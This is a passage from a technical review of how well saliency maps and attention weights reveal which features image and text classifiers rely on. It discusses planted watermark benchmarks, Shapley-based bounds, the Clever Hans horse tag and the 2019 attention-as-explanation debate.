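A bump of height $\varepsilon$ with sides no steeper than $L$ must be at least $2\varepsilon/L$ wide, and the fraction is that width as a share of the range. A random query has at least that chance of landing on the bump. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the share is 0.4, and five queries find the response 92% of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten pixels that have to change together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries.

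That is feasible for a small suspected watermark but not for every group of pixels in a photograph. Querying also requires a suspected feature to start with. An attribution could suggest one, and queries could then test it. This would expose false alarms, but it wouldn't reveal a shortcut that the attribution missed.

### Correlated features and retrained models

Definitions also conflict when several features carry nearly the same information. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider three demands on a ranking of features:

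- It is faithful if it places $j$ above $k$ whenever the model's attribution for $j$ is higher.
- It is stable if it stays the same when someone retrains the model with a different random seed.
- It is complete if it decides every pair, with no ties. (Bilodeau and colleagues use the same word for scores that add up correctly.)

No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two features, $j$ and $k$, are so alike that some training runs favour one and some the other. A complete ranking has to put one above the other, say $j$ above $k$. A stable ranking keeps that order for every trained model, so it is unfaithful to the models that rely more on $k$. Caraker and colleagues also verified the proof by computer. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, and on a breast cancer dataset the order of correlated features flipped about 48% of the time.

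Their solution is to train perhaps 25 models, average the attributions, and report a tie between features whose averages don't clearly differ. A bank might then report that income and the ratio of debt to income matter about equally, instead of naming whichever ranked higher in the latest training run. But the average describes what models trained on these data tend to use. The deployed model may use only one of the two features, so an applicant who asks why that model refused a loan could get a misleading answer.

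Someone inspecting a single network loses little by giving up stability, because correct explanations of two networks should differ if the networks rely on different features. The planted-feature test also avoids much of the difficulty, because Attr% adds up the attribution over the whole region. The correct total stays the same even if a network relies on the left half of a watermark in one training run and the right half in another.

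### Errors that no definition excuses

Zhou and colleagues argue that no method should highlight features the model ignores, however the method defines attribution. That claim needs a qualification, because Chen and colleagues had a reason to credit body mass index even though the mortality model ignored it. The reason disappears if the ignored feature is also unrelated to the label and to every other feature, like a white border added to randomly chosen images. Neither version of the Shapley value credits such a border, because it doesn't help prediction and carries no information about the world.

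A map can also clearly be wrong by leaving a feature out. When the labels are random and the watermark is opaque, a nearly perfect network has to rely on the watermark's region. No suppressor outside the region could improve the prediction, and no correlated feature could replace the watermark. A Gradient map that left the region dark might still list the slopes correctly, but it would be wrong about both what the network relies on and what predicts the label.

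## Whether saliency maps find a feature that a classifier must use

Zhou and colleagues ran four experiments on bird photographs to test whether saliency maps mark an artefact that a network must use to be accurate. They trained a network on a standard bird dataset, picked the four pairs of species it confused most often, and gathered 1,200 new photographs of each species from Flickr. High accuracy on such similar birds would look superhuman even if the network had achieved it by using an artefact left in the data.

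They planted five kinds of artefact:

- **Blur** softens everything outside a circle, as camera movement or editing might.
- **Brightness** dims the centre of the image.
- **Hue** shifts the colours in a vertical stripe.
- **Noise** replaces random pixels in a vertical stripe with random colours.
- **Watermark** prints "IMG" and four random digits somewhere inside a fixed rectangle.

The networks were ResNet-34s that started from random weights. The saliency methods were Gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP (in its GradientSHAP version).

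For the first experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, each on a random pair of similar species with a random kind of artefact. They reassigned the labels with $r=0.5$ and altered only the images whose new label was positive. The results cover only the 70% of networks that exceeded 95% accuracy. Zhou and colleagues expected Attr% in the joint effective region to be close to 1, whatever the size of the region.

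No method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best. On average, it put 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random map. Its success depended strongly on the kind of artefact, which a developer looking for an unknown artefact can't know.

### What an attribution share of 69% means

Suppose the region covers a share $\rho$ of the image, and the map is on average $k$ times brighter inside the region than outside. Then

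$$\mathrm{Attr\%} = \frac{k\rho}{k\rho + (1-\rho)}$$

With $\rho = 0.1$ and $k = 10$, this is $1/1.9$, or about 53%. Anyone looking at the map would easily see the region, but its score is only slightly more than half of that required by the test.

| Share of image covered by the region | Attr% of a map ten times brighter inside | Brightness ratio needed for an Attr% of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 1,881 |
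| 10% | 53% | 171 |
| 40% | 87% | 29 |

The same map scores much better on other measures. For the 10% region, its cosine similarity with the correct answer is 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. On a test of only the brightest tenth of the pixels, the map is exactly right.

Zhou and colleagues allow Attr% to fall only slightly below 1, because other features can seldom have misled such an accurate network. But these images have about 50,000 pixels, of which about 45,000 lie outside a 10% region. Slight responses to those pixels add up and lower Attr%, even if they never change a prediction. For dimming, blur and hue, the surroundings can also help a network to read the altered part. So an Attr% well below 1 does not by itself show that a map is useless, even for a watermark.

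The maps still do poorly, though. Even for SHAP, the best of the five, the averages correspond to a region only about 3.3 times brighter than the rest, which is easy to miss in a patchy map. The region's size also doesn't affect comparisons in which the region stays the same. These can show whether a map responds when the network comes to depend on an artefact, or when the artefact becomes fainter or disappears.

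### Growing reliance and faint artefacts

In the second experiment, Zhou and colleagues computed maps at intermediate stages of training. The network must rely more on the artefact as its accuracy rises, so they expected Attr% to rise too. It rose most consistently for SHAP on watermarks. For other combinations of method and artefact, the rise was very slight or obscured by noise.

The rise may be smaller than they expect. With random labels, a network at 70% accuracy already gets all its accuracy above chance from the artefact, so it has no other useful feature to rely on less later. Only its response to useless pixels should shrink. Still, a developer could not tell from most of these maps whether a network had just begun to use an artefact or depended on it completely.

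A later experiment found a similar gap between attribution and reliance. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes networks trained to tell zebras from horses, with watermarks on varying proportions of the training images. The researchers divided the images into 12 segments and ranked them by attribution under a version of LRP. Once the proportion passed 25%, the watermark's average rank improved only from about 2.3 to 1.5, while its effect on accuracy grew from 3.6 percentage points to 50. By then the network called every image with a watermark a zebra and every image without one a horse. The rank had little room to improve because it cannot go below 1. This result is mostly good news for somebody looking for artefacts, because the watermark ranked near the top before it had much effect on accuracy, but the rank gave little idea of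 how large that effect was.

Zhou and colleagues' third experiment varied how visible the artefact was. They trained another 100 networks in groups of five, changing only the visibility within each group. For example, the watermark's font size ranged from 7 to 15 pixels, and the noise replaced between 2% and 10% of the pixels in its stripe. A faint artefact might produce steeper slopes, which would help the gradient methods, but the program that cuts the image into patches for LIME might miss it.

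Neither effect showed up consistently. Attr% changed steadily with visibility only for SHAP on watermarks, where it was higher for the more visible ones. Attr% need not change with visibility, because a good map should find whatever the network uses, bright or faint. Disappointingly, though, no method made up for people's difficulty in seeing faint features, and the most successful combination did worst on the watermarks that people are most likely to overlook. Part of SHAP's rise may come from larger letters filling more of the fixed rectangle. *Feature salience* also reports that highly visible watermarks appear even in maps from networks trained without any, so conspicuous marks attract attribution for reasons unrelated to the network's reliance on them.

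### How much attribution the Shapley value requires

When $r$ is above 0.5, the bird also predicts the label, and it is no longer obvious how much attribution the artefact should get. Zhou and colleagues use the Shapley value to set a minimum. The two players are $M$, the region of the artefact, and $O$, the rest of the image. The sum they share is accuracy, with $a(S)$ for the expected accuracy when only the parts in $S$ are visible:

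$$v(M) = \tfrac12\big[a(M) - a(\varnothing) + a(M,O) - a(O)\big]$$

The formula for $v(O)$ is the same with $M$ and $O$ exchanged. With nothing visible the network can only guess, so $a(\varnothing) = 0.5$. The artefact reveals the label completely, so seeing the rest of the image adds nothing and $a(M) = a(M,O) = p$, the network's ordinary accuracy. The original content cannot beat the ceiling set by the reassigned labels, so $a(O) \le r$. The two values add up to $p - 0.5$, and the artefact's share is

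$$\frac{v(M)}{v(M)+v(O)} = \frac{2p - 0.5 - a(O)}{2p-1} \;\ge\; \frac{2p - r - 0.5}{2p-1}$$

For a near-perfect network, $p$ is about 1 and the minimum becomes $1.5 - r$. If $r = 0.7$ and $a(O)$ is as high as it can be, then $v(M) = \tfrac12(1 - 0.5 + 1 - 0.7) = 0.4$ and $v(O) = \tfrac12(0.7 - 0.5 + 1 - 1) = 0.1$, so the artefact should get at least 80% of the attribution. At 95% accuracy, the minimum is 78%.

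Zhou and colleagues compared this with maps from 120 networks, covering the five artefacts, six values of $r$ from 0.5 to 1, and four pairs of species, two of them similar birds and two easy to tell apart. All 120 networks exceeded 95% accuracy. On watermarks, SHAP's Attr% clearly fell as $r$ rose. Gradient also followed the predicted range, but only on images that had the watermark. The other artefacts showed no such trend, even with SHAP, which is supposed to approximate Shapley values. The similarity of the two species did not seem to matter either.

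This experiment is weaker evidence than the other three, although Zhou and colleagues find its result concerning. Its Shapley value divides up accuracy over a whole dataset, while a saliency map explains one output for one image. At $r = 1$, a network could recognise the birds and ignore the watermark. A correct map would then give the watermark no attribution, although the formula requires at least half.

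The similarity of the species shouldn't matter anyway, because Zhou and colleagues define $a(O)$ by comparing the network's answer for one image with the label of another image that has the same visible content. At $r=0.7$, both images kept the old label with probability 0.49 and both got the opposite one with probability 0.09. A near-perfect network therefore scores 0.58, and the artefact's share is 92%.

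### Features whose absence matters

On an image without the watermark, a correct map should mark the place where it is missing. Zhou and colleagues found that maps often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Their explanation is that the network looks for a watermark and falls back on "negative" if it finds none. A simple version of the negative score would be

$$f_{\text{neg}}(x) = 1 - \max\big(0,\; m(x) - \theta\big)$$

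where $m(x)$ is the strength of the evidence for a watermark and $\theta$ is a threshold. Without a watermark, $m$ is well below $\theta$ and a small change to any pixel leaves the score at 1. The slope is zero, so the Gradient map is dark in the very place that decided the answer. LIME has a different problem. It can hide a watermark by greying out a patch, but greying out patches of an unmarked image will not create one. GradientSHAP at least has a chance, because about half of the test images it uses as baselines contain the watermark, and the path from one of those to the unmarked image takes the watermark away. That may be one reason why SHAP did best.

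*Introduction to Computer Vision* includes a small experiment with the same pattern. Every training image of an automobile had a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top-left corner, and no image of a cat did. On test images with the square, the brightest point of the gradient map fell on it 96% of the time. On images without the square, it fell in the empty corner only 56% of the time. For Grad-CAM the figures were 100% and 92%, so a map can sometimes locate a missing feature quite well. Because the labels were not random, the network could also have used the car or the cat, and some of the maps that missed the empty corner may have been right.

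A feature is even harder to find when it has no fixed location. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny network to decide whether an image contained a green pixel among 8 to 12 red, blue or purple ones. For the "no green" output, the network learned a positive weight for the other colours and a negative weight for green. When applied to an image without green, Integrated Gradients highlighted the other pixels, which carry no information about the class. It couldn't highlight the missing pixel, because that pixel had no particular location.

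Hesse and colleagues' remedy, which they call non-target attribution, is to explain the "no green" output on an image that contains green. The green pixel then gets a negative score, which shows that it suppresses this output. A measure that takes absolute values, such as Attr%, would lose this information because it discards the sign. The method also needs an image that contains the missing feature, and a negative score can be noise.

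Hesse and colleagues trained a network on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch beside it and no malignant one did. The patches received 40% of the attribution, and when the malignant lesions had the patches instead, the network was right only 2% of the time. The researchers then trained networks with a penalty for attributing the "benign" output to the patch. The patches' share of attribution fell to 8%, but these networks still recognised only 17% of the malignant lesions that had a patch, apparently because they still used the absence of a patch as a sign of malignancy.

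Penalising the non-target attributions as well raised this to 43%. Average accuracy on images without patches reached 81%, the same as for a network trained on unbiased data. The 43% is still far below the 88% the same networks achieved on malignant lesions without a patch, although Hesse and colleagues say that penalising both kinds of attribution removes the bias. The first penalty trained the networks directly to produce innocent-looking maps, so the drop from 40% to 8% comes from a harsher test than ordinary use. Hesse and colleagues report the same conclusions for a vision transformer, an image network built from attention layers. In ViT-B/16, another standard vision transformer, inserting a suppressing patch significantly affected 615 of the 768 neurons they examined in the last layer.

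### Features that interact

A network may also need to combine several features, which Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, studied with a benchmark called SMERF. Each image is a black square of 64 by 64 pixels that may contain a white letter (A or B), a large box and a small box, all in random places. Three options for the letter and two for each box make twelve groups of images. Seven rules determine the labels:

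- Two rules depend on one object, either the presence of the large box or the identity of the letter.
- One rule gives a positive label only if both boxes are present.
- Four rules are conditional. In one, the small box decides the label if the large box is present, and otherwise the letter decides it.

Kim and colleagues trained a network on each rule and checked its accuracy in each group. Because some groups differ by a single object, this shows whether the network follows the rule. *XAI-Units* (2025) criticizes synthetic benchmarks in general because an imperfect trained network may not follow the rule behind its data, and it uses handcrafted networks instead. This criticism applies only weakly to SMERF, where the lowest accuracy in any group was 90% and most were close to 100%.

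They tested ten saliency methods, some in several versions. For one measure, they took the brightest pixels in each map, as many as the correct objects contain, and divided the overlap between these pixels and the objects by their union. They counted a score above 0.5 as success, which requires about two thirds of the chosen pixels to lie on the correct objects. This threshold is lenient, because for the rule with two boxes, a map that marked the large box perfectly and missed the small one would score 0.76.

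On the two single-object rules, most methods passed on average, but Gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvnet and guided backpropagation did not. On the five rules with interacting objects, no method reached 0.5. When the other main measure, share of attribution, was used, Integrated Gradients, LRP and the related method DeepLIFT just passed 0.5 on average but failed in many of the individual groups. Scores showed the same decline from single-object to interacting rules on larger networks (AlexNet and VGG16). When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method scored far below 0.5 in its worst group, even on the single-object rules.

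The attribution shares depend partly on the image backgrounds. The large box covers 2.4% of the image, so a Gradient map would have to be 40 times brighter there than elsewhere for the box to receive half the total attribution. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline always assigns zero attribution to a black background. It loses this advantage when the background is a photograph.

Some of the failures on interacting rules also depend on what the scores are supposed to mean. The conditional rule above can be written as

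$$f = (1-b)\,t + b\,s$$

where $b$ and $s$ are 1 if the large and small boxes are present, and $t$ is 1 if the letter is B. Consider an image with the large box and a B but no small box. The output is 0, and changing the letter would make no difference, so SMERF counts only the large box as correct. In 13 of the 15 versions of the methods, this was the group with the lowest share of attribution on the right object, and most maps favoured the letter. With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives

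$$\mathrm{IG}_t = \int_0^1 (1-u)\,du = \tfrac12, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_b = \int_0^1 (-u)\,du = -\tfrac12$$

where $u$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. The Shapley values are the same. Relative to a blank image, the letter pushes the output up and the box cancels it, which is a reasonable description of the rule. It is just not an answer to the question of which objects matter in this image.

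A person who doesn't know the rule can't make that distinction from the map. In examples, Integrated Gradients, one of the better methods in the benchmark, highlighted nearly every object whatever the rule was. In one image, the large box seemed to be the most important object even for the network that used only the letter. The earlier test with questions about coloured shapes found only a small drop on complex questions, so interactions don't always make these methods fail. But SMERF leaves out cases where the object that decides the label is missing, so its averages probably overstate how well the methods work.

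Newer methods that try to measure interaction directly have had trouble too. *GridVQA-X* (2026) tests explanations of models that answer questions about images, where the answer depends on the image and the words together. One method, InterSHAP, estimated less interaction as the questions became more complex, when it should have estimated more. Its score on one type of question fell from 0.921 to 0.629.

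### Small shapes and vision transformers

Grad-CAM and related methods struggle with small features because the grid in a network's last layer can be as coarse as 7 by 7 cells. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* hides shapes on *Where's Waldo?* pages and includes very small ones to expose this weakness. Four networks, including a transformer called Swin-Tiny, learned to classify the shapes with about 99% accuracy.

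The benchmark uses the known positions of the shapes to judge other evaluation measures, not to rank the saliency methods. It applied ten methods to the four networks and checked how closely each measure agreed with the maps' similarity to the true shapes. The widely used Average Drop, which measures how much confidence the network loses when it sees only the highlighted parts, agreed least. A map with the value 0.5 at every pixel except two can score about as well on it as a real explanation. Agreement was highest for ARCC, a new measure that combines a deletion score called ROAD with measures of how compact and stable a map is.

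A shallower layer has a finer grid, for example 56 by 56, but produces noisier maps. The same paper therefore multiplies the maps from several layers, so that a pixel stays bright only if it is bright in every map. On ordinary photographs, this usually raised the ARCC scores for the three convolutional networks. On Swin-Tiny it improved only one of the five methods, and the score for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, fell from 0.15 to 0.07. Multiplication also can't restore a feature that is missing from one of the maps. These scores come from photographs whose important features aren't known, where ARCC may be misleading, especially as blurring a map can be enough to improve its ROAD score.

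Nishankar and colleagues scored individual methods on transformers by how much of their attribution fell inside the outline of the main object. The outlines covered 18% of the image on average, and no combination of method and network put more than 60% of its attribution inside them. By the formula for Attr%, 60% means the object was about seven times brighter than its surroundings, so the best maps were better than that figure suggests. Grad-CAM's share was 58% on a convolutional network and 56% on the standard transformer ViT-B/16, but 27% on EfficientViT-B2, which uses a simplified form of attention. Every position in the last layer of EfficientViT-B2 draws on the whole image, and they found that its features were spread more evenly, so the map's peak often missed the object. Gradient's share was 44% on the convolutional network and 30% on ViT-B/16.

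Some of the attribution outside the outlines may be correct, because this benchmark has no planted features. Neither set of results shows how often a given method would find a planted watermark in a vision transformer.

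## Whether saliency maps mark features a classifier does not use

A map that highlights a watermark is evidence of a shortcut only if the map would have looked different for a network that ignores the watermark. Zhou and colleagues could not check this with random labels, because every accurate network in that test had to use the artefact. The same question applies to the best-known success of saliency maps, in which they highlighted a copyright tag on photographs of horses.

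### The copyright tag

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a collection of about 10,000 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a convolutional network pretrained on the much larger ImageNet collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises local patterns statistically and passes the summary to a linear model. Both classifiers recognised horses about equally well.

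For one horse picture, LRP's map for the neural network highlighted the horse and rider, while its map for the Fisher vector classifier highlighted a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which nobody had noticed. When the researchers erased the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer found a horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier found one. Erasing the tag hardly affected the neural network's prediction or its map.

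Other papers have drawn conclusions about the tag from maps alone. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) states that a single test image can be enough to detect a classifier's focus on the tag. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) presents a range of LRP maps for a VGG16 network trained on the same photographs, to reflect uncertainty about the explanation. The tag was bright even at the 5th percentile, and the paper treats this as confirmation that the network used it. But the tag is conspicuous, so the map might have highlighted it even if the network did not use it.

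### Cats, dogs and a translucent logo

*Feature salience*, which Clark, Oliveira, Wilming and Haufe published in February 2026, tests that possibility by including networks for which a watermark was useless. The researchers made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat photos and 4,800 dog photos. In the class-dependent version, a pale logo appeared near the top of 80% of the dog photos and 20% of the cat photos. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of each, and the third version had no logo. The researchers trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version.

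The logo changes a pixel of brightness $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1, to

$$x' = 1 - w(1-x)$$

with $w$ between 0.2 and 0.4. A medium grey of 0.5 becomes 0.8 to 0.9, and some of the picture still shows through. The logo covers 12% of the image.

The next table gives the probability, in per cent, that a network rates a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. Guessing would give 50.

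| Training data | Tested with class-dependent logo | Tested with balanced logo | Tested without logo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-dependent logo | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced logo | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No logo | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks in the first row had learned a shortcut, since they did best when the logo predicted the label and lost 13 points when it did not. The networks in the second row did about equally well in all three tests.

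The researchers then made maps for every test image with and without the logo. They measured the relative importance of the watermark (RIW), the average absolute attribution per pixel in the logo's area divided by the average for the whole image. RIW equals Attr% divided by the area's share of the image, so if the area covers 12% of the image, an RIW of 2 means it gets 24% of the attribution.

They considered four explanations for a high RIW, each with its own prediction:

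- If maps mark informative features, RIW should be much higher for networks trained with the class-dependent logo. Because the logo's position is fixed, an empty space there is informative too, so RIW should be similar on images with and without the logo.
- If maps mark suppressors, networks trained with the balanced logo should score well above those that never saw it, since they may have learned to subtract the logo from the picture.
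- If maps mark novelties, RIW should be high only when a network trained without the logo meets it for the first time.
- If maps mark whatever stands out visually, RIW should be high whenever the logo is in the image, with little difference between the networks.

These are the averages for test images with the logo. LRP-ε and LRP-αβ are versions of LRP, and LRP-αβ weights positive and negative contributions differently.

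| Method | Trained with class-dependent logo | Trained with balanced logo | Trained without logo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| GradientSHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

Without the logo, the averages for the same area were between 1.0 and 1.2. Across the three kinds of network, the logo's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in RIW, depending on the method. Whether the logo had been class-dependent or balanced in training explained at most 3%. Results were similar when the logo's position varied. The researchers conclude that visual salience is the main influence on the maps and that what the network learned matters little.

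They also computed two "maps" that involve no network. One was the image itself, with each pixel's brightness as its score. The other was a Laplace filter, a simple edge detector that compares each pixel with its four neighbours:

$$L_{i,j} = x_{i+1,j} + x_{i-1,j} + x_{i,j+1} + x_{i,j-1} - 4x_{i,j}$$

The edge detector's output is zero where the image is smooth and large at an edge. Its RIW was about 1.7 on images with the logo, the same as for four of the five methods on the balanced networks. The plain image had an RIW of 1.4.

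Three members of the same group, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), had made a similar comparison earlier in *XAI-TRIS*. They placed Tetris-like shapes on various backgrounds, so that the informative pixels were known, and tested 16 attribution methods. In some settings an edge filter beat nearly all of them. This reflects badly on the methods, but it also shows a weakness of such benchmarks. When the informative shape has the sharpest edges in the image, an edge filter can find it without any information about the task, so a good score for an attribution method is also hard to interpret. *Feature salience* therefore calls for benchmarks in which the informative features blend into the background.

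### Pixel values and baselines

The researchers repeated the experiment with the colour scale reversed, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The pictures look the same to a person, and the networks were about as accurate as before. But GradientSHAP and LRP-ε now gave the logo's area less importance with the logo than without it. Integrated Gradients did the same for the networks that had seen the logo in training. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the area more importance with the logo.

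This may be because Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP multiply a pixel's gradients by its distance from a baseline, which here was zero, and LRP-ε often behaves much like gradient times input. If the gradients were equal everywhere, gradient times input would reproduce the image, which has an RIW of 1.4. Brightness could therefore account for much of the RIW of 1.7 that these methods gave on the balanced networks. With the scale reversed, zero means white, so a pale logo is close to the baseline and gets little attribution.

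The scores from these three methods therefore depend on the numbers used to encode the logo. "Visual salience" is not quite the right name for this, because the logo is equally visible under both scales. A defender of the methods could blame the baseline, which also made a large difference in the test with coloured shapes. *Feature salience* deliberately uses the default settings of standard software, since users seldom have correct answers to tune against.

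A second experiment changed the lightness of whole photographs, 15,000 of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. In the class-dependent version, the researchers darkened half of the animal photographs and brightened half of the vehicle ones. Networks trained on these scored 96.8 on similar images but 64.3 when lightness no longer indicated the class. Each image had separate channels for hue, lightness and saturation, and the researchers asked how much attribution went to lightness.

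Darkness and brightness were equally informative in this version, so a method that marks informative features should have given lightness more attribution in both dark and bright images. Four of the five methods gave it more in bright images and less in dark ones, regardless of the network's training data. Multiplying by the pixel value would also produce this pattern. Only deconvolution behaved as desired. Its attribution to lightness rose for both dark and bright images, and only in networks trained with class-dependent lightness, although it had the second-lowest score in the test with coloured shapes.

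### Reasons for the networks to respond to the logo

The logo affected the output even of the networks trained without it. Their score fell from 89.8 to 87.1 when half the test images had the logo, and to 84.7 when the logo was mostly on dogs, which suggests that it pushed these networks towards "cat". A map that marks what affects the output should therefore highlight the logo, so the fact that RIW was highest for these networks is not necessarily an error.

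This defence is limited, though, because the maps gave the balanced logo more importance in these networks than they gave the logo in the networks that had learned the shortcut, even though adding it lowered their scores less (2.7 points against 7.3). Such scores are a crude measure of how strongly a network responds. The change in the logit when the logo is added to each image would be a better measure, and it would be easy to compute from the pairs of test images.

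The balanced networks are harder to defend, since the logo told them nothing and barely affected their accuracy. They may still have needed its pixels, because part of a cat or dog can be visible through it. Solving the logo's formula for the original brightness gives

$$x = 1 - \frac{1-x'}{w}, \qquad \frac{\partial x}{\partial x'} = \frac{1}{w}$$

With $w$ between 0.2 and 0.4, the slope is between 2.5 and 5, so a network that fully corrected for the logo would respond 2.5 to 5 times as strongly to small changes in those pixels as it would without the logo. This is a form of suppression, and it could raise RIW even if the network used no shortcut. Suppression doesn't explain why the scores followed the colour scale, so brightness probably still accounts for much of the result.

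The 3% figure also understates the effect of training because it includes the images without the logo, which are half the data and on which the maps hardly differ between networks. On images with the logo, the published averages and standard errors imply that class-dependence accounts for roughly 10% to 20% of the variation. This is still little help to a developer with one network and one set of maps, who can't tell that an RIW of 2.0 is suspicious without knowing that a harmless network would have scored 1.7.

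The class-dependent logo was not a very strong cue, either. A classifier could score 80 from the logo alone and almost 90 from the animals alone, so even a perfect method need not have given the logo most of the attribution. Zhou and colleagues avoided this ambiguity with random labels. Their average for SHAP, 69% of the attribution in 40% of the image, corresponds to an RIW of 1.7, the same score that GradientSHAP gave the useless logo. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because RIW can't exceed 2.5 for a region that covers 40% of the image, while the limit for this logo is about 8, but an average of 1.7 does not establish that a network uses the region.

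RIW also discards the signs of the scores. In a network that had learned the shortcut, most of the logo's pixels might raise the score for "dog", while in a balanced network their effects might cancel. Absolute values would make the two look alike. The experiment with zebras and horses in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* averages the signed scores over each segment first, so that opposite signs cancel, and its results are more encouraging. The saliency maps for every network were computed on the same watermarked test images, so the watermark was equally conspicuous for all of them. The watermark still ranked higher when more of the training zebras had it, with a clear signal once about 15% did. But horses never had the watermark, so the experiment includes no network for which the watermark was common but useless.

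On images without the logo, the class-dependent networks' maps barely marked the empty space, although the logo's absence was evidence for "cat". Saliency maps are known to have difficulty with absent features, which may explain some of the variation that *Feature salience* attributes to visual salience. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) also reports that ordinary attribution methods fail to expose some patch-based shortcuts. Its alternative method traces a prediction back to regions of particular training images, where the patch is present.

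### The horse pictures again

The conclusion that the Fisher vector classifier used the horse tag still holds, because it rests on the edits and not on LRP. The map helped by drawing attention to the corner. Inferring a shortcut from a bright tag without a check like these edits, as *How Much Can I Trust You?* does, is not justified.

The 2019 study also contains some evidence against the idea that LRP simply marks whatever stands out. The neural network's map left the tag dark, even though the researchers computed it using LRP-αβ with the same two parameter values that gave an RIW of 3.0 for networks trained without the logo. But the two cases differ in many ways, including that the earlier network was much larger and was trained on far more photographs, and that the tag was in a corner, where it did not cover the animal. Comparing the neural network with the Fisher vector classifier is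 not a clean test either, because the Fisher vector classifier's maps came from other LRP rules.

A less famous finding is harder to explain by salience. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the neural network's maps by similarity and noticed an odd cluster among those for aeroplanes. The researchers had padded the photographs to make them square by repeating the border pixels, which for aeroplanes usually produced plain blue strips. The network was using these strips, and its output changed strongly when the researchers padded the images differently. The strips have no edges to attract attention, and people had missed them when they looked through the maps one by one.

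No direct reply to the 2026 study seems to have appeared. Two of the horse study's authors, Müller and Montavon, continue to use attributions to find artefacts. With Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, they rewrite an image as a sum of patterns $d_j$ with strengths $\alpha_j$, then score the patterns instead of the pixels. One version divides each pixel's LRP score $R_i$ among the patterns that make up the pixel:

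$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{\alpha_j d_{j,i}}{x_i}\,R_i$$

If $R_i$ is roughly the slope $g_i$ times the pixel value $x_i$, the pixel value cancels and leaves $\sum_i g_i\,\alpha_j d_{j,i}$. Slopes of opposite sign can now cancel, but the score grows with the strength of the pattern, so a bold watermark might still rank highly in a network that makes little use of it. Another version subtracts the pattern from the image and records the change in the output, $f(x) - f(x - \alpha_j d_j)$, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they erased the tag.

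## Whether attention weights mark the words that decide a prediction

Unlike saliency maps, attention weights don't require anyone to choose a baseline or a colour scale, because the network computes them itself and uses them to make its prediction. A reader who sees a large weight on "waste" in a film review naturally concludes that this word made the classifier call the review negative. In 2019, several groups published papers with contradictory titles after testing that conclusion.

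### Other weights, same prediction

If attention explains a prediction, very different weights should produce a different prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this mainly on bidirectional LSTMs. They kept the rest of each trained network fixed and shuffled the weights of every text 100 times. In many texts the output hardly changed, even when one word had held a large share of the weight. They then searched, text by text, for weights $\tilde a$ as far as possible from the original weights $a$ that left the output $\hat y$ almost the same:

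$$\max_{\tilde a}\; \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde a, a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad |\hat y(\tilde a) - \hat y(a)| \le 0.01$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for weights that do not overlap. The search often found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to 0.69. In one negative review, it moved the attention from "waste" to words such as "was", and the output stayed at 0.01. Reading the weights as an explanation would therefore mean accepting "was" as readily as "waste".

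They also compared how attention and gradients rank words. On long film reviews the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.37, so the two rankings put about 68% of word pairs in the same order, where chance would give 50%. On posts about hockey and baseball the correlation was only about 0.1. Attention did better on hospital notes from patients with diabetes, where a few words nearly determine the diagnosis and moving the weights did change the output.

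Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that no network produced the substitute weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them and searched for new ones for each text separately. An average film review in their data has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights while keeping only one output the same, and it was likely to succeed. Wiegreffe and Pinter also point out that finding a second explanation does not make the first one false.

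In their view, a fair alternative has to come from a network that learns to produce it for every text. So they trained a new network $A$ to match the original network $B$ in its predictions while moving away from it in its attention:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_A, \hat y_B) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(a_A \,\|\, a_B)$$

TVD measures the difference between the predictions, KL measures the difference between the weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favors different weights. The attempt largely succeeded. On film reviews, the new network had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original, and the average JSD between their attention weights was 0.615. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that this should worry anyone who wants attention to provide the only faithful explanation of a prediction, though they found that the separate searches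 had exaggerated how easily the weights can be changed.

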